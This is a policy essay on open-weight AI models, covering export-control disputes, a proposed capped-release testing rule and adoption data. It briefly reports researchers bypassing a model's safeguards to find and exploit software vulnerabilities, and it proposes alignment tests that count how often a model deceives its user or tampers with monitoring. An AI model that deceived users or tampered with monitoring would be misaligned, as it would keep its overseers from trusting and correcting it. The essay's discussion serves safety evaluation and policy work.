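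Finally, the option to withhold a model loses its value once rivals can get the same capability elsewhere. If a Chinese lab would match an American model in six months, keeping the American one closed delays access to that capability by about six months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models attackers and defenders who both look for substitutes for a restricted system. Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. For example, a foreign intelligence service might find a substitute more easily than a hospital. But other considerations, including irreversible losses, can still make restriction the better policy. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

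*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare public release with giving a new model to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. Across five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the effect on welfare depended on the size of the jump between generations, not on how capable the newest model was. The inputs came from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so the exact results deserve little weight. But it makes sense that a short delay matters much more when the next model is a big improvement, which is what people who expect a fast takeoff predict.

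### What Amodei asked for

In Anthropic's July 27, 2026, reply to its critics, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good."

His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He considers China's government the most capable threat, but not the only one. He thinks it does not matter whether such models have open weights, since the most dangerous one may be trained in secret for the Chinese military. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems and pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, because developers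 lose control of them. But stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear, since legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

Amodei asked for three things instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and it should crack down on smuggling and other workarounds.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier.
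- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing.

The tests would check models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thought testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He saw some chance of that because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

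He agreed with much of the industry letter supporting open weights, including its claims about competition and customers' control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted testing to settle the matter.

Under Amodei's proposal, developers could presumably release a powerful open model that passed the tests, so he was not asking Washington to keep all strong American weights closed. The administration, by contrast, exempted American open models from its testing framework in August. Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments is still a reason for caution about American releases, because chip controls achieve less if a rival can download models trained on American chips.

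### Ball's objection to an open-weight world

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worked on the Trump administration's support for open weights before joining the company. On July 17, 2026, he posted observations about Kimi K3 (reposted in full by onusoz, 2026). His objection to a world dominated by open-weight models was mainly economic.

He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI infrastructure. Lambert agrees, arguing that good open models reduce the profits that closed labs can reinvest, and that investors who expect lower profits will put in less money. But Lambert welcomes the slowdown because it gives society more time to adapt and spreads power among more companies. The effect on the American lead depends on whether American labs would slow down more than Chinese ones. They might, since they spend far more and need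 high revenues to keep doing so. But a lab that relies on following the leader would also slow down when the leader does.

Ball also predicted that a world of open models would probably end in "full AI communism," with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, a prospect he called "a dystopian hellscape." If nobody can earn enough from models to pay for training them, taxpayers will have to. He said that while he was in government, a surprising number of people lobbied him for a federal data center costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models cheaply and give them away.

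The objection is also a problem for Hedlin's advance market commitment, though the commitment would at least leave the labs in private hands. Ball's prediction is less likely to hold if companies can fund open models with money from their other businesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, mentions Google's funding of Android as a reasonable counterexample but doubts that the same approach could cover the current cost of frontier AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings draws the opposite lesson from Chinese labs' success and told Krywko that giving up on open weights would be a mistake.

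Ball thought that models as strong as K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous. In a later post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that openly distributing frontier models was approaching the point where its national security implications would be "simply too severe," unless there was a major technical breakthrough in safety. He also predicted that the administration would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating regulatory uncertainty. Many readers took this as a recommendation, but Mowshowitz says Ball opposes a ban.

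Francis would go much further than Ball or Amodei. He reasons that foreign labs can distill any model the public can use, so he questions whether Anthropic should sell its next model at all. He suggests that the government help pay for frontier training and keep the full models for itself and its partners, while the public gets heavily weakened versions. This follows from making the American lead a priority, but it would be expensive, because a lab that can't sell its best model loses the revenue that paid for it. Francis admits that none of this may be necessary if customers keep choosing American models.

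The three therefore disagree about what the government should do. Ball fears an industry that depends on the state, while Francis wants the state to finance the most important part of it. Amodei wants regulators to test models and would use the results to decide whether open ones are too risky. Only Francis recommends almost no promotion of open models, and his case depends most heavily on self-improving AI.

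### Commercial interests

Amodei and Ball both work for companies that depend on selling closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights days before the industry letter came out. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, shared Brookings' worry that the largest companies could capture their regulators.

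OpenAI and Google initially did not sign the letter, but did so over the weekend before Amodei's statement, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Signing committed them to very little, because a company can oppose restrictions on open models while keeping its own best model closed.

Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said that had never been his goal. The measures he does support would also disadvantage some of Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to check his claims about risk against independent tests. Ball at least held his view before he had a stake in it. More than two years before joining the argument over K3, he wrote that frontier AI might one day become too dangerous to release openly.

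### The shutdown of June 2026

Supporters of closed models say that someone can switch the models off if necessary. The US government showed in June 2026 that this is possible. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

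At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that they were offline by the end of the evening.

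The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, the government took a closed model offline over abilities that a Chinese competitor also offered.

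The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about misuse. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

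If the model had been open, the government could have done little more than tell American cloud companies to stop hosting it. But cutting off access to the closed model was a crude measure, since an order aimed at foreigners also cut off every American customer.

*Model Panic*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the shutdown revealed a "kill switch" and undermined the government's own effort to get the world to adopt American AI, because developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not commit to a technology that officials in Washington can turn off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown and advertised it as a model that nobody could take away. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in one day. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge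 Group, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to look at alternatives, including Chinese open models.

There is some evidence that customers moved. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily among models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later, while that of Z.ai's GLM models rose from a reported zero to 6.7%. The zero can't be right, because the same analysis shows an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, roughly 2% of the total.

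The shutdown probably explains only part of this shift. GLM-5.2 was new, free to download and about a tenth of Fable's price, so it would have attracted users anyway. Fable's launch had also temporarily raised Anthropic's share from 19.1% the week before. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models unusually easily. Large companies with long contracts move more slowly, and most had barely started using Fable before the shutdown.

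R Street is still right that relying on closed models has a real drawback. Washington values its ability to cut off access, and foreign customers have good reason to fear it. Clear rules about when the government may intervene would reduce that fear, and Anthropic has asked for a transparent process set out in law. But a foreign government planning for a crisis would still have to assume that Washington might cut off its access. An American open model could reassure such a customer if it were good enough, but Lambert's ranking of the leading labs' best models in July 2026 did not include one.

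## The case for releasing open models only up to a capability limit

A government may want foreign developers to build on American models but not want the best ones published. Under capped release, it supports open models up to a tested capability limit, and stronger models stay closed. Supporters bet that most of the benefits of open models come from ordinary work and most of the danger comes from a few unusual abilities.

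The benchmark scores that Amazon published with Ergo suggest that an open model can be good at professional work without being good at machine learning. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 86.3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5. On FrontierML, a machine-learning test, Muse Spark Open scored 2.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9. But GDPval-AA may be too easy to separate good models, since the gap was much wider on AutomationBench-AA, another test of professional work (49.7 against 68.5). Programming is the hardest case for a cap because it is both the best-established use of open models and a large part of what AI researchers do.

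### A rule for deciding

Before supporting a release, a government could require the model to meet three conditions:

1. It passes tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks.
2. It does not exceed the best open model already available by more than a set margin.
3. It cannot substantially automate AI research.

For the first condition, testers need the weights, because attackers will have them too. They should first train the guardrails out of the model, then measure what it can do. For cyber risk, they could have it break into simulated company networks. For biological risk, they could ask novices to plan laboratory work, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare the results. For alignment risk, they could set the model long tasks and count how often it deceives its user or tampers with monitoring. A good alignment result applies only to the version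 tested, since anyone can retrain the model afterward.

OpenAI did part of this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level and added little to what other open models could do.

The second condition needs a list of tests and a margin for each. Let *s* be the new model's score on a test, *b* the best score of any model whose weights people can already download, and *m* the margin. The model meets the condition if

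*s* ≤ *b* + *m*

on every test. An average would be simpler, but a model with one alarming ability and several mediocre ones could pass it. Reviewers should also ignore models that a company has announced but not yet published. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it planned to keep the weights to itself until early November, according to Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*. Counting the model immediately would have raised the limit about two weeks before anyone could download it.

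Whether a model passes can depend on which tests are used. Ergo led the other open models on only one of Amazon's public tests, FrontierSWE v2, where it beat GLM 5.3 by 1.3 points. On Amazon's three internal tests, it led by 6.8, 7.4 and 4.0 points. If the limit allowed a five-point lead over other open models, Ergo would pass on the public tests but fail on two of the internal ones.

Public test scores may also be inflated. Lambert thinks developers of the best open models tune them a little toward well-known benchmarks. If so, reviewers who rely on those scores will overestimate the existing models and set the limit too high. Private tests are harder to train for, but he points out that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. A government could keep its tests secret but let a few independent laboratories inspect them.

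Benchmarks such as FrontierML give a quick estimate of whether a model meets the third condition. A trial would be more convincing. Teams of engineers would do the same AI research projects, some with the new model and some with the tools available when the policy began. The policy could then define "substantially" as a number, such as finishing 1.5 times as fast. Even a careful trial could underestimate the danger, because it would measure how much one model helps a small team, not what a rival could do with a hundred thousand copies running at once.

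### One release worked through

Suppose an American company seeks support for two versions of a model called Juniper. The table uses a five-point margin for the benchmarks. The best existing open-weight scores come from Amazon's comparison, and all three belong to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Everything else in the table is invented.

| Test | Limit | Juniper | Juniper Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks broken into, out of 40 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
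| Novices' gain over web search in planning virus work | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| Tampering with monitoring, per 1,000 tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 82.9 | 80 | 76 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 68.3 | 66 | 58 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 34.6 | 42 | 31 |
| Speed of AI research compared with earlier tools | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.2× |

Juniper passes the safety tests, though only narrowly on hacking, and stays within the margin on both programming tests. It fails on FrontierML and in the research trial, so the government declines to support its release and the company sells it as a closed service. Juniper Small passes everything. It is slightly worse than Kimi at software engineering and slightly better at machine learning, so a developer who prefers an American supplier gives up little by choosing it.

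Three months later, a Chinese lab publishes a model that scores 41 on FrontierML. The limit on that test rises to 46, so the full Juniper now meets the second condition. It still fails the third, because the limit in the research trial doesn't depend on what anyone else has released.

Critics can fairly object that pegging a limit to Chinese releases lets China set that limit. But Chinese labs can raise only that limit, not the others, and only by openly releasing a stronger model. Fixed limits have the opposite problem, because they don't change when Chinese models improve. Once a Chinese open model passes a fixed limit, refusing to support an equally capable American model keeps little capability from rivals and sends developers to the Chinese one.

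Something like this may already have happened with hacking. Lambert judges that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos. The research group Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. If Washington had set its cyber limit in April 2026 at the level of Mythos, by autumn it would have been refusing support to any American model that could compete with GLM 5.3, which was already free to download.

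A government could waive a fixed limit whenever an existing open model exceeds it. But if it does so for every risk, Chinese releases will determine the whole policy. The waiver is easier to defend for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, than for biology, where defenses may take years to develop. For AI research, the case for a waiver depends on how much a second open model would add. If Juniper is much cheaper to run than the Chinese model, or better at a research step the Chinese model handles badly, publishing it could still speed up a rival's work.

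### When tests miss something

Testers may also discover a danger after the weights are out, when someone combines the model with better software or trains it further. A government can reduce this risk by setting its limits well below the level it considers dangerous. It can also require the developer to offer the model as a closed service for several months before releasing the weights. During that time, the developer could watch how people try to misuse the model, and outside researchers could look for abilities that the tests missed.

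Meta's latest release came after a delay of this kind, though perhaps not for this reason. On August 10, 2026, the company said it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). It published Muse Spark Open on October 15, after more safety training.

A few months may not be enough to settle an argument about risk. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open model in April. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by that view but said he was nervous about it. GLM 5.3's weights had been public for about two months by then, and he still could not tell how many of the new vulnerabilities people had found with open models. Regulators would often have to make decisions with evidence no better than this.

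A cap limits how much capability the country gives away if the tests prove wrong, but it can't guarantee that every supported release is safe. It protects less if the tests miss the most dangerous ability.

### What American companies hold back

OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish one class of model and sell access to a stronger one. Amazon is a partial exception.

| Company | Open-weight model | License | Closed models |
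|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full |
| Amazon | Ergo | Amazon Ergo Open-Weights License | Earlier Nova models |

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it reasoned about as well as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* places gpt-oss a tier below the frontier.

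Meta comes closest to stating a capability limit on open models as company policy. On October 12 it introduced its *Muse Wonder* (2026) series, which it called its most capable models, and offered them only through its paid interface and coding product. Three days later it released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

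Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had already released version 1.3 by early September but would not say whether it would release its weights. If Lambert is right, the open model is two steps behind Meta's best.

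Meta also did something close to what the rule's first condition requires. It said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework, which covers the most severe risks. It published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report only "soon." Meta should have published the full report first, because nobody can reverse the release if outsiders later find a flaw in the evaluation.

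Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, notes that anyone can download Ergo, whereas Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed. In its announcement, Amazon compares Ergo with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic but mentions no stronger model of its own. Ergo is near or below the level of existing open models because Amazon hasn't overtaken Moonshot, and Amazon isn't visibly holding back a stronger model. Amazon earns its money from cloud computing, so it might well keep releasing its best model openly if it caught up with Anthropic.

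The licenses don't cap capability either, because their terms may bring the developer money but leave the model's abilities unchanged. Besides its revenue threshold, Meta's license includes an acceptable-use policy. Lambert notes that its terms extend to the model's outputs, which leaves developers unsure whether they may train other models on those outputs. TrustList's *Ergo* confirms that Amazon also wrote its own license. Florian Brand, Lambert's podcast co-host, describes it as a revenue-sharing license with a use policy.

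Company practice resembles capped release mainly in its results, because OpenAI, Google and Meta have a commercial reason to keep the models they give away less capable than the ones they sell. They may narrow that gap when competition gets tougher, so a government that wants the gap for security reasons can't count on companies to maintain it.

### The developers who want the best model

A cap might drive away the developers whom the policy is meant to attract. Lambert's account of the market gives this objection some weight. He writes that before Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, the best American open models were largely irrelevant to customers who needed leading performance, and he now calls them "behind but relevant."

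He also finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. This suggests that an American model doesn't have to beat Kimi to win developers, but it's unclear how far behind it can fall and still win them. The second condition is fairly generous, since it lets American companies release models slightly better than the best Chinese open model. Most of the risk of losing developers comes from the fixed limits. If Chinese labs publish models that exceed those limits and Washington doesn't raise them, the American alternatives will fall further behind with each release.

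Some users care about other things as much as performance. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that people want to know what data went into a model. This matters particularly in healthcare, government and humanitarian work. Most developers of open-weight models don't fully disclose their data, so the government could make disclosure a condition of support. A capped American model would then offer transparency that its stronger Chinese competitors mostly lack. That would help win over a health ministry, but probably not a startup looking for the best free programming model.

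### Support that a government can stop

Even a well-designed limit may need to change quickly, so capped release works best if the government can stop its support. Stopping support doesn't recall a released model, but it keeps the government from funding the next one. Computing time is the easiest support to withdraw, since a training run can't continue without chips. The government can also pay grants in installments and withhold the next one if a model fails a test. When a purchasing contract ends, an agency can decline to buy the next model and keep running the one it has.

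Hedlin's advance market commitment falls in between, because the government would have to set its criteria years ahead. A lab could deliver a model in 2028 that meets safety standards written in 2026 but no longer looks safe. If officials are allowed to tighten the criteria until delivery, investors will trust the commitment less, and attracting investors is a large part of its purpose.

The government could pay for any model that meets the performance criteria and decide at delivery whether the company may publish it. The company would be paid either way, so it would have less reason to hide a dangerous ability from the testers. The government might spend billions of dollars on a model that stays closed, though it could still use the model itself.

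A promise always to open the best American model is much harder to abandon. Companies would plan products around it, and breaking it would damage trust just when the government had a reason for alarm. Agreements with partner countries can create the same problem. If a country builds its tax system around an American open model because Washington has promised to open the next version too, halting releases would cause a diplomatic dispute. The country could keep using the weights it has, but it would lose the improvements it was counting on. Washington could instead promise security fixes and technical help for the released model for a fixed period, and make no promises about its successors.

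Companies that benefit from openness may resist a halt even if no formal promise prevents one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in August arguing for American open models and urging Washington to support them. With Jensen Huang gone from Nvidia, Lambert named the heads of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as the likeliest allies in a crisis. Lambert thinks open models need such allies to protect them from hasty regulation, but the same people could also delay a justified halt.

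The government can make this harder by writing the stopping rule before anyone depends on the money. Support could end automatically when a model fails a test, and the whole program could lapse each year unless officials renew it. Companies would still lobby over renewal, with sellers of closed models opposing it. But supporters would have to win the argument again each year, and a stalemate would end the spending.

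### Who sets the limit

Many people on both sides of the debate accept some form of limit. Wang wants the center of open-source AI to stay in the United States, yet Meta keeps its best models closed. Hedlin would attach safety criteria to public funding, Lambert would delay the release of the strongest open models, and Amodei would test for dangerous ones. They disagree about where the limit should be and who should set it.

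The White House has not set a capability limit for open models. Its August framework exempts them and, according to Axios, explicitly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The government could still have the testers who review closed models check open models whose developers seek public support. Its classified cyber tests would cover only part of the first condition, so it would also have to find or build tests for biology, alignment and AI research.

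European law already has a similar limit. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Kitson notes that the exemption ends when a model poses a systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers can calculate that number before release, so this threshold is much easier to apply than a test of AI research ability. But it is cruder, because distillation can produce a capable model with less computing.

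An American cap that works only through public support would have a larger gap. Meta and Amazon can pay for their own training, so they could forgo that support and publish a model above the limit. Washington could require any company that receives support to submit all its open releases for testing, including those it funds itself. This might work with Reflection, which depends on open models and has federal customers, but it would have less effect on Meta. Congress would probably have to make the tests mandatory to keep the strongest weights closed at every company.

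## Does wide adoption bring lasting influence?

The case for promoting American open models assumes that developers who start with an American model will keep using it, and that the United States will benefit when they do. There is good data on which models people download, but less on how long they keep using them, and hardly anyone has measured how much the supplier's country benefits.

### The download race

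*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed count, covering about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It uses download figures from Hugging Face and assigns each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. It leaves out image generators and other specialized models, because a small tool for sorting text can get a huge number of downloads without much effect on AI development. Lambert campaigns for American open models, so a large Chinese lead suits his argument, but the list of tracked models is public.

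By this count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American ones 723 million and European ones 163 million. China's lead comes mostly from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads. All other Chinese developers together had about 210 million, less than half the 476 million of Meta's Llama.

The Chinese share of new derivatives followed the same pattern, rising from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on a personal computer.

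Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had a total of 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The Chinese labs whose large models alarm policymakers in Washington have only a small share of downloads.

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. A company's automated tests might fetch a small model every night, while a cloud provider might fetch a large one once and serve it to thousands of customers. Downloads therefore tend to overstate the use of small models and understate the use of large ones. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but say that other measures of use show the same trend. This agreement supports their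 conclusion about who leads, but the size of the lead remains uncertain.

Another weakness is that they removed suspicious spikes only from the data up to July 2025, so some of the growth since then may be noise. Chinese models took the lead at almost exactly that point. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole shift, since Chinese models also gained in derivatives and hosted use.

A separate study by Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), *Economies of Open Intelligence*, covers Hugging Face downloads since 2020 and counts them more strictly than the site does. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, it found that China had 44.2% of downloads of popular new models and the United States had 27.9%. This ratio of about 1.6 to 1 matches Lambert and Brand's totals. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, over three times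 what Lambert and Brand found for more than two years. Alibaba presumably counts more models and more sites, so its figure is of little use for comparing it with competitors.

The gap in derivatives has kept growing. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had. The fall report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), puts Qwen's total above 170,000. The fall report also estimates that AI agents created about one in seven new repositories (project pages) on Hugging Face in September, so more derivatives no longer necessarily means more developers.

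Some American releases did well that fall. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning reached 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B reached 1.25 million. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini received 6,921 likes in 13 days, a record for a Western model, but Qwen3.8-27B had received more than 13,000 in its first month.

### Comparing models of different sizes

A small model will nearly always beat a huge one on raw downloads because it costs so much less to run. Lambert and Brand therefore propose a Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

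*RAM* = *D* / *C*

Here *D* is the number of downloads a model has a given number of days after release, and *C* is the number the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. The tenth-ranked model is the benchmark, rather than the average, because one hit can raise the average enormously. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days, when the benchmark for its class was about 1.5 million, so it scored about 4.

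OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. It was popular, but it had little competition. By late May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, while the second most popular model with 100 to 250 billion parameters had 6.1 million and the tenth had 3.5 million. A score of 20 means that a model dominates its size class, which doesn't necessarily make it one of the most widely used models overall.

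High scores don't always last. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after 30 days but only 7 after 90. This makes gpt-oss-120b's six months of holding its position more impressive than its launch. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B also started strongly, at 17, and still scored 11 after two months.

Lambert and Brand also list the most downloaded models in each size class. The table shows the leading American and Chinese model in each, with lifetime downloads in millions as of May 23, 2026.

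| Parameters | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Gemma 3 1B (36.5) | Qwen3 0.6B (108) |
| 1–5 billion | Llama 3.2 1B (68.6) | Qwen3-VL 2B (206.8) |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B (152.4) | Qwen2.5 7B (133.8) |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b (68.3) | Qwen2.5 14B (37.6) |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B (21.6) | Qwen3-Next 80B (15.3) |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b (37.8) | Qwen3 235B (4.4) |
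| Over 250 billion | Llama 3.1 405B (20.6) | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8) |

American models led four of the seven classes. Lifetime totals favor older models such as Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, but the two gpt-oss models had been out for less than ten months. By the benchmarks Lambert and Brand use, the best Chinese open model had been stronger than the best American one since late 2024, so gpt-oss gained its users without being the most capable open model.

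### What researchers choose

Published research offers another way to measure adoption, because a paper shows that somebody actually used the model. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers and identified 157,446, dated January 2023 to June 2026, whose authors used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Dunivin trained software to exclude papers that mentioned a model only in passing or whose authors had only used ChatGPT to help write them.

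Papers that use a single family of models are the most informative, since the researchers had to choose one. OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% of these papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen reached 22.0%. Llama peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and fell to 8.6%, and DeepSeek had 3.0%. OpenAI's gpt-oss had 0.7%, but its share may rise because papers appear months after the work is done. In papers that compare several families, Qwen appeared almost as often as GPT (62.1% against 64.6%).

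Much of Qwen's success comes from scientists in China. Dunivin estimated how often researchers would choose each kind of model, adjusting for date and field. In 2026, the estimate for Chinese open models was 37.1% among papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation. Among papers with no visible link to China, it was 9.2%, compared with 18.5% for other open models. Western open models were therefore still about twice as popular outside China among researchers who relied on one family. These estimates are shaky because Dunivin could find the authors' country for only about 40% of the 2026 Qwen papers.

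Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found instead that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies define engagement, since a paper can mention Qwen without using it. Dunivin's measure seems better for judging influence.

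AI researchers rely on open models more than other scientists do. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one. Graduates who learned on Qwen may bring it to their employers, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

### How long users stay

The lead in open models has already changed hands twice. The French company Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, and Qwen's had reached 69% by February 2026. Mistral and Meta each lost first place within about a year of their peak.

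Customers of hosting services switch even faster. In January 2025 Llama processed 37.4% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. By August its recorded share was zero, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data only on the ten most used open models each month and no Llama model made the list. This steep fall followed the release of Llama 4 in April.

DeepSeek then had trouble keeping its customers. Its share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when a Xiaomi model released the month before had 27.2%. China kept the lead throughout because its labs went on releasing attractive new models, not because customers were attached to the old ones. In July 2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter, open or closed, were all Chinese, according to 龙玥's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

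Llama's downloads held up much better than its hosted use. They rose from 324 million to 476 million in the six months to March 2026, after Llama had dropped off OpenRouter's list. Llama also still accounted for about 10% of new derivative models, despite having few new releases.

In Interconnects, Lambert attributes this kind of persistence to high setup costs, which he argues typically keep a business from replacing an open model once it finds the model good enough for a particular task. For example, an insurer that had trained Llama to sort claims would have to repeat the training, check the new model's mistakes and perhaps satisfy a regulator again, all for a task that Llama already does adequately.

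This is plausible, but Lambert gives no data for it, and download counts can't show whether it's true. If the insurer runs its own copy for five years, Hugging Face may record a single download. Some of the millions of new Llama downloads probably come from automated tests and old tutorials, which aren't evidence of loyalty.

Businesses may also be getting better at switching models. 龙玥 reports that, according to analysts at the bank UBS, about 60% of companies have limited their AI spending in some way, and many now use "model routing," in which software sends easy tasks to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. A company with this software can try a new model on one task without rebuilding everything else.

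Developers probably keep a model in finished products for years but choose again for each new project. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert expected Qwen's advantage to take "year(s) to unwind," which fits this pattern. When a market is growing quickly, new projects soon outnumber old ones. An early lead therefore helps, but much less than it would if users were locked in.

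### What adoption has bought so far

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China's open strategy reinforces its industrial dominance, because wide adoption helps Chinese labs improve their products and better products attract more users. The paper was written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

Wide adoption is well documented, but there is less evidence that it makes the next model better. Jin and colleagues found that the best derivatives repeatedly match or beat the official models of the same size, especially among small ones. But anyone can download those derivatives, so an American lab can learn from improvements to Qwen as easily as Alibaba can. Meta's experience also doesn't fit the theory well. In late 2024 more developers were building on Llama than on any other model, yet Meta lost them with its next release.

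Evidence that wide adoption brings developers revenue is also weak. A download earns the developer nothing, and when a customer pays to use an open model, the money may go to a hosting company that did not develop it. Lambert expects the business around open models to become larger than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but he expects many companies to share the revenue and competition to hold prices down. In that case, a country gains from having good hosting and software companies, whether the models they use are American or Chinese.

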